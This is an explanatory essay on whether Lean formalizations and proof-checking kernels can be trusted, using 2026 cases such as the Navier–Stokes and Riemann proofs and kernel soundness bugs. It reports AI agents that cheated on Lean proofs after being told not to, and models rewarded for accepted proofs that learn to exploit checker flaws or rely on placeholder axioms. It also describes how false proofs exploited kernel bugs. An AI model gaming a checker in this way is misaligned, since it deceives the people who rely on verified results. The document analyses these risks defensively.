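Mathematics should be easier to formalize than a refund policy, because mathematicians define their terms exactly. The most prominent recent test is the 166-page proof about fluid flow whose formalization in Lean took 17 hours. The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid treated as continuous. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether speeds in a flow that starts out smooth can grow without limit in a finite time.

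OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that it can. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem together and found a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then formalized the proof in Lean. OpenAI released the written proof and the Lean code.

The problem has an official wording, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements:

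- A and B: if no outside force acts on the fluid, a smooth motion always stays smooth. A is about a fluid that fills all of space, and B is about one whose motion repeats periodically in every direction.
- C and D: for some smooth starting motion and some smooth outside force, no smooth motion continues for ever. C and D cover the same two kinds of space.

OpenAI says it has proved C and D. The description of the Lean code, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states the formal theorem for C in words: for every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.

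C allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid. Someone who reads in a headline that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" may miss this and picture a fluid with no outside force. Both A and C are official versions of the problem, so OpenAI did not change the question. But A and C could both be true, so a proof of C doesn't show what happens without the force.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed an answer to that question on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported a few days later that a numerical certificate their proof depends on had not yet been released, and that nobody outside the team had reported checking that the formal statement was the right one.

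### Who has compared the statements

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out that people still have to make sure that the formal statement in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof is equivalent to the one that mathematicians set out to prove. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggested that the Lean code "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics", but anyone who runs the code can confirm only that it proves the formal theorem. (Whether Lean itself might accept a false proof is a separate worry.)

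Checking that the formal statement says what the user meant is much less work than checking the proof, because a reader needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses. For the Navier-Stokes problem, these include the definitions of smoothness, a solution and bounded energy, and a mistake in any of them could change the theorem. In the comments under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader thought that a wrongly coded problem statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and added, "Presumably that's been checked carefully by now." Another warned that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalized.

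The presumption is plausible, but there is little public evidence of such a check. OpenAI's announcement names no outside reviewer of the formal statement. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", which shows that he took the result seriously but not that he had read the Lean definitions. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said that the problem "may finally have been resolved". In a statement quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute said it shared mathematicians' excitement "as we contemplate the announcement". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

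The most specific outside opinion comes from a critic, the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen, who led a study that found mismatches between the Lean code and the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, published in November, he nevertheless thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. By the end of that month, nobody seems to have reported an error in the formal statement, which specialists had been able to read for more than two months. The statement is therefore probably right, but the reason to think so is that many people have had the chance to object, which is the social process De Millo and colleagues described in 1979.

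### The proof on paper and the proof in Lean

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a different mismatch. Even if the Lean theorem is exactly the one intended, the Lean proof may not follow the written argument. The paper separates two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, a model receives a theorem already stated in Lean, along with a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate every definition, statement and argument into Lean without changing what they mean. Success at the first task establishes the theorem but doesn't show whether the written proof is correct.

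A small example makes the point. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra this wrong proof:

1. p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
2. Both factors are at least zero when x is at least −1.
3. So p(x) is at least zero.

The first two lines are both false. At x = 0, the product in line 1 is −1 but p(0) = 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which the model used when the researchers asked it to write the argument in Lean. Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had passed might conclude that the original proof was sound.

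The researchers found subtler differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper limits how sharply the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary, given how smooth the input is. To control m derivatives of the solution (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof sums a different infinite series. Elsewhere, the paper bounds an effect of the pressure using one quantity, while the Lean version uses two quantities and a different argument, so the bounds are hard to compare.

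Neither difference casts doubt on the final theorem, because the Lean proof is complete without the stronger estimates. Bastounis and colleagues say that Lean has not shown the written proof to be right, so it needs the same peer review as any other paper. They do not claim that it is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

How much this matters depends on what people want from the proof. Someone who only wants to know whether C is true can ignore the written version. A mathematician who wants to use the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in other work cannot rely on the Lean code for it. The case of Baker's theorem showed how faulty methods can spread to other papers. Ana could have the same problem if a language model writes the explanation that accompanies a verified verdict. She might take a wrong explanation of a correct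 verdict to her employer.

### Ways of checking a formalization

The most direct remedy is to have experts read the formal statement. OpenAI did this for its next big claim, which concerned Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in physics. The company chose a committee of five outside physicists, who checked that the Lean formalization corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, although its members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The formalization is about a million lines long. Supporters of a guarantee have this division of labour in mind, with people judging what the theorem means and a kernel checking whether it has been proved.

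In November, Alpöge also posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. A few days later the same newspaper reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. Both reports may be accurate, since specialists can rerun a proof without checking its statement, but a reader who saw only the word "certified" would probably assume that somebody had done both.

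Most people who understand a company's leave policy can't read formulas. Amazon's system therefore also displays its rules in structured English, generated from fixed templates such as "if ... then ...". A language model would write more fluently, but it might describe the rule the author intended instead of the one in the file. Reviewers can still overlook errors, especially late in a long list of rules, and they are likely to find a familiar phrase such as "a year's service" clear even when its formal definition is wrong.

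Testing the formal statement on known cases catches some errors that reviewers miss. The company could enter employees who joined one month, eleven months and thirteen months ago, and compare the results with what its staff know to be right. If the one-month employee joined in December, the result would expose the faulty definition of "service". Amazon's system can also use the solver to generate cases from the rules. If a reviewer sees a case that should be impossible, such as an eligible employee with a month's service, the error must be in the rules, because no question was translated.

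Mathematicians can test definitions in the same way. The theorem for C is that no smooth solution exists for certain data. If the definition of "solution" were so strict that nothing qualified, the theorem would be trivially true. To rule this out, they can prove in Lean that a fluid at rest, with no force acting on it, counts as a solution. They can also prove that the definition of a smooth force excludes one that jumps suddenly, since a looser definition would make breakdown easier to prove. Such tests can't cover every mistake, but each takes little effort compared with the main proof, and the kernel can check them.

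Redundant translation is the easiest remedy to automate, but the evidence for it is the weakest. In Amazon's test, it mostly made the system refuse more often. It might work better on the policy than on the answers, since the airline's reviewers found the most instructive mistakes in the rules. For a mathematical problem, two people could formalize the statement independently, and a language model could then try to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. A successful proof would rule out mistakes that only one person had made, but not a shared misunderstanding. A failed attempt might reveal where the versions differ.

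The timing of the check also matters. If the same model writes the formal statement and searches for the proof, it can succeed by choosing a statement that is easier to prove. Hales avoided this in Flyspeck by fixing the statements before he invited proofs. A similar risk arises when a chatbot revises its answers until Amazon's system approves them. In one experiment, researchers let a language model revise each answer up to ten times. For 14 questions that the source documents could not answer, Amazon's system eventually approved one answer, while the panel of three language models approved nine. Even with the stricter checker, a company should review answers that passed only after several attempts.

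None of these remedies proves that the formalization is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no general method could. They say that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than deciding whether programs stop, so even a machine that could decide this for every program could not resolve the ambiguities in every text. People can still formalize a particular statement correctly.

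A system can also let the user choose between translations. When the translations in Amazon's system disagree, it shows the user two of them and a case that fits only one. For Ana, the two readings might be "has worked here for twelve months" and "joined before this year", and the case might be an employee who joined last month. She can see which reading is wrong without knowing any logic.

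## Whether the checker can be trusted

Once Ana has picked the right reading of "a year's service", her answer still depends on the kernel, the program that checks the proof. Like any program, the kernel can have bugs, and it may accept a proof it should reject. It also relies on a compiler, libraries and a processor, any of which can be faulty. All of these are part of the trusted base, meaning everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For decades the main worry was that an honest mistake in a proof would happen to trigger a bug and go unnoticed. In 2026 people deliberately searched for such bugs with language models and found quite a few.

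### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that a simple procedure reaches 1 from every positive whole number. The procedure halves the number if it is even, otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. It contained no steps marked as unproved. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone could have used the same flaw to "prove" anything, including the Collatz conjecture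 itself. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the error in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define new types of object, and some definitions refer to another type inside themselves. For these, the kernel skipped a check on part of what it received. Lean's ordinary front end rejects the malformed definitions, so the kernel accepts them only if a program sends them to it directly. De Moura describes this as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. It is the same sort of mistake as forgetting the second comparison in the miniature kernel's modus_ponens.

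Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week out of date. It had a different flaw, which Jeremy Chen had already reported and was gone from the current version. The false proof exploited both flaws. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

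### Searching for flaws with language models

Other evidence supports Breitner's explanation. In March 2026, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to prove a contradiction in proof assistants, with experts guiding it. It found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and several in independent Lean checkers. The researchers warned that the systems had not received equal guidance, so the counts shouldn't be used to rank them. That summer, newer models helped people find several flaws in Lean's official kernel, which makes the earlier failure to find any look less impressive.

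Patrick Hulin found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. Hulin's flaw did not affect comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. The Collatz flaw was more serious because it got past comparator as well.

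The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's release notes for 10 August list twelve changes to it. Five of them fixed definite soundness flaws, which are ways to prove something that does not follow. Two of these flaws affected people using comparator without a second checker. Several of the other changes only added precautions.

Eleven days later came another release, with fixes for three more flaws that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Lean's notes on that release describe each of them:

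- To check a proof, the kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. It remembered its earlier answers and chained them together, so it might call A and C equal because it had matched each of them with B, even though it would have answered "no" if asked about A and C directly. Its verdict could therefore depend on the order of the questions.
- The kernel also has to tell statements apart from data. When it could not finish working out which of these an expression was, it treated the expression as data when it should have rejected it.
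- Lean's runtime keeps a count of how many places refer to each object in memory. If the count went past its maximum, the object's memory could become corrupted, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory somebody could turn this into a proof of a contradiction.

The third flaw was in the same supporting code as the fault the lean-zip tests exposed in April. The August release also stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean give wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions.

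According to Lean's September notes, Selsam's three flaws can be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source but not to people who only work with their own code. The flaws therefore matter for a system like Ana's, which puts a kernel behind a language model so that nobody has to trust the model. When Google DeepMind asked 100 AI agents to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, 14 per cent of the agents cheated after being told not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

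A model can learn to exploit flaws in the checker even if it has no goals. If its training rewards every proof that the kernel accepts, it rewards false proofs that exploit a flaw as much as real ones. Developers who train a model this way are in effect searching for flaws in their own checker, whether or not they mean to.

### A fault outside the kernel

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine formalization, which took 13 million lines. The short version exploited a fault that Trail of Bits found while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. This time the fault was not in the kernel.

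Lean can carry out a calculation by applying the logical definitions step by step, or by compiling the calculation into machine code, running it, and trusting the result. The second way is much faster for large calculations. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a function for extracting part of a text that returned an empty text under its logical definition but the whole original text when compiled. Together, the two results imply that an empty text is not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, can be proved from that contradiction.

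Lean's developers had a fix for part of the problem within about three hours of the report, and for the rest after five days. A careful user could have spotted the false proof before either fix, because Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. For this theorem, the list contained three standard axioms and a fourth that came from trusting the compiled code. Accepting the fourth adds the compiler to the trusted base.

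The same list exposes a cruder trick, which is to use a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result for the time being. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a review published in September 2026, mentions an audit of 44 proofs written by a language model, all of which had compiled. The auditors rejected 19 because they relied on the placeholder. In a system that answers questions for the public, software should check the list of axioms every time and reject any proof that uses an axiom it does not recognize, since Ana is unlikely to ask for the list.

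### A smaller kernel or more kernels

Experts disagree about how to make kernels more trustworthy. Paulson discussed the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. His complaint, as the title suggests, is that Lean's kernel does too much. He wrote that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and for all he knew someone would find "a new and monstrous bug" the next day.

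The code at fault in the Collatz case is an example. HOL Light has a kernel of about 500 lines, with no special rules for types such as lists. When a user defines one, code outside the kernel builds it from simpler things and proves, using the basic rules, that it behaves as it should. If that code is wrong, the kernel rejects a step, as it would with a faulty tactic, and the user doesn't get the new type. Lean's kernel handles such definitions itself, so a mistake there can make a false theorem provable. Two of the five soundness flaws in the list of 10 August were in how Lean's kernel handles definitions that refer to another type inside themselves.

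One reason Lean's designers built these things into the kernel is that it can then calculate directly with functions that users define on the new types, whereas HOL Light has to prove each step of the calculation. Lean's kernel has also grown over time, and Broekhoff (2025) lists several kernel extensions among the changes in Lean 4. Moving all of this out of the kernel now would probably mean designing a different system, and it would not have prevented every flaw found that summer. Even a 500-line kernel relies on a runtime, and an overflowing memory counter can corrupt a program of any size.

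De Moura's answer is to use several kernels. In January 2026, before any of these flaws came to light, *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) described Lean as having a small trusted kernel and proofs that people can export and check independently. De Moura kept this view after the Collatz case. He pointed out that the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, and concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. Lean's notes on the fix include a promise to invest in more independent kernels and checkers.

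The two proposals are compatible, and Paulson's would make De Moura's easier, since a small kernel takes less work to rewrite from scratch. Paulson's design reduces the number of flaws in the checker itself, while De Moura's gives the people who receive its results a way to challenge them. De Moura's is more useful to Ana's union if it suspects that the company's checker is out of date or that somebody has tampered with it.

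### How much a second checker adds

The usual argument for a second checker is that the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

If that is right, the benefit is large. Suppose each of two checkers has a flaw that somebody knows how to exploit on 20 days of the year, and the dates are unrelated. Both are then vulnerable at the same time on about 20 × 20 ÷ 365 days, or roughly one day a year. The benefit depends heavily on prompt updates. If the user is three months late updating the second checker, its flaw stays exploitable for about 110 days, and the overlap grows to six days.

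This calculation treats the flaws as independent, but the record from the summer of 2026 suggests that some are not. It also includes lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself.

| Flaw in Lean's official kernel or runtime | Fix released | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check on a kind of definition (the Collatz case) | 28 July | nanoda did not share it; lean4lean did |
| Chained comparisons | 21 August | nanoda rejected both of the false proofs built on it |
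| Confusion of statements with data | 21 August | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean is thought not to have the flaw |
| Overflowing memory counter | 21 August | checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Lean4lean had the Collatz flaw because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel. A checker that copies another's code provides little independent check on that code. Nanoda's failure is harder to explain, because Bailey wrote it independently and it still accepted one of the false proofs that Selsam's findings led to. Two programmers who implement the same complicated rules can easily overlook the same unusual case, particularly if one consults the other's program to learn the rules.

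Three flaws are far too few for an estimate, but if nanoda shared one in three of the official kernel's flaws, adding it would remove only two thirds of the danger. That is useful, but a checker whose flaws were independent of the kernel's would remove far more. A third checker helps if it differs from both. Running current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean would probably have caught every false proof in the table, because at least one of the three rejects each.

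Deliberate search for flaws is a further problem, even when the two checkers' flaws are unrelated. Suppose a door has two combination locks, each with 1,000 settings. A burglar who learns only whether the door opens may have to try a million pairs, but if each lock clicks at its correct setting, 2,000 attempts are enough. Checkers are like the clicking locks because anyone can download them and test them separately, and sometimes a single false proof can combine a flaw from each, as happened in the Collatz case. A second checker therefore multiplies the protection against accidents but may only double the work for someone searching for flaws.

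A company could make the search harder by keeping one of its checkers secret, or at least by not reporting which checker rejected a proof. The drawback is that Ana's union could no longer run the same tests. It seems better to train a model against one checker and accept its proofs only after a different checker has passed them, because the training then gives the model no feedback on the second checker.

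### Checkers that come with a proof

A kernel is a program, so people can try to prove it correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave this idea some publicity in their joint statement about Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library.) The proof is 17 million lines long, more than anyone can read, so belief in it rests almost entirely on checkers.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities ran several checkers, including two, con-leche and con-ron, with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an export that contained only the proof, with no program that could interfere with a checker, which rules out the kind of attack Hulin had found. Their statement certifies the formal wording of the hypothesis as well as the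 proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), that wording is identical to a definition already in Mathlib.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. All 175,187 files of the proof had compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick used in the short "proof" of Fermat's theorem. Nanoda and con-leche had accepted the complete export. Lean4lean had also accepted every file, as *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports, but on 22 November the official kernel was still checking the export. This is about as much checking as any proof has received. Because the checkers differ in design, it is hard to believe that the same flaw got past nanoda, lean4lean and a checker with a soundness proof.

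Researchers proved a version of HOL Light's kernel sound in stages. They first gave every statement of the logic a meaning in set theory and proved that each rule leads only from true statements to true statements, much as the one-paragraph argument did for the miniature kernel. They then wrote the kernel's functions in a form they could reason about and showed that these functions do no more than apply the rules. This second stage addresses the gap between the rules and the code, which the argument for the miniature kernel left open.

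Such a proof needs assumptions of its own. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the set theory has to be stronger than the logic whose soundness it establishes, though few people who ask about prime numbers or medical leave doubt set theory. More practically, a proof about a kernel's source code doesn't cover the runtime underneath, so it would not have ruled out the overflowing counter. A proof assistant also had to check the soundness proof, and that assistant's kernel might be flawed too. The risk is lower if people wrote the soundness proof in good faith, because they would use the flaw only by accident. It is higher if a language model wrote the proof and its only objective was to get it accepted.

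A verified checker also has to read its input correctly. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checkers that AI agents built and verified to check the results of other reasoning programs. Six independent reviews examined the formal definition of the language used for these results, and four found serious faults, although the agents' own tests had passed completely every time. In one case, two parts of the system interpreted the same symbol differently, and together they certified a false result even though each worked correctly by itself. A soundness proof starts from what the checker has read, so it can't reveal that another program read the same file differently. The mismatch came to light only when an outside reviewer produced a specific counterexample.

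The size of the trusted base depends heavily on the question. Alpöge's theorem needs a rich logic, a large library and a kernel with many special cases. Ana's proof has five lines and uses two rules, so her union could write a checker for it in an afternoon or go through it by hand.
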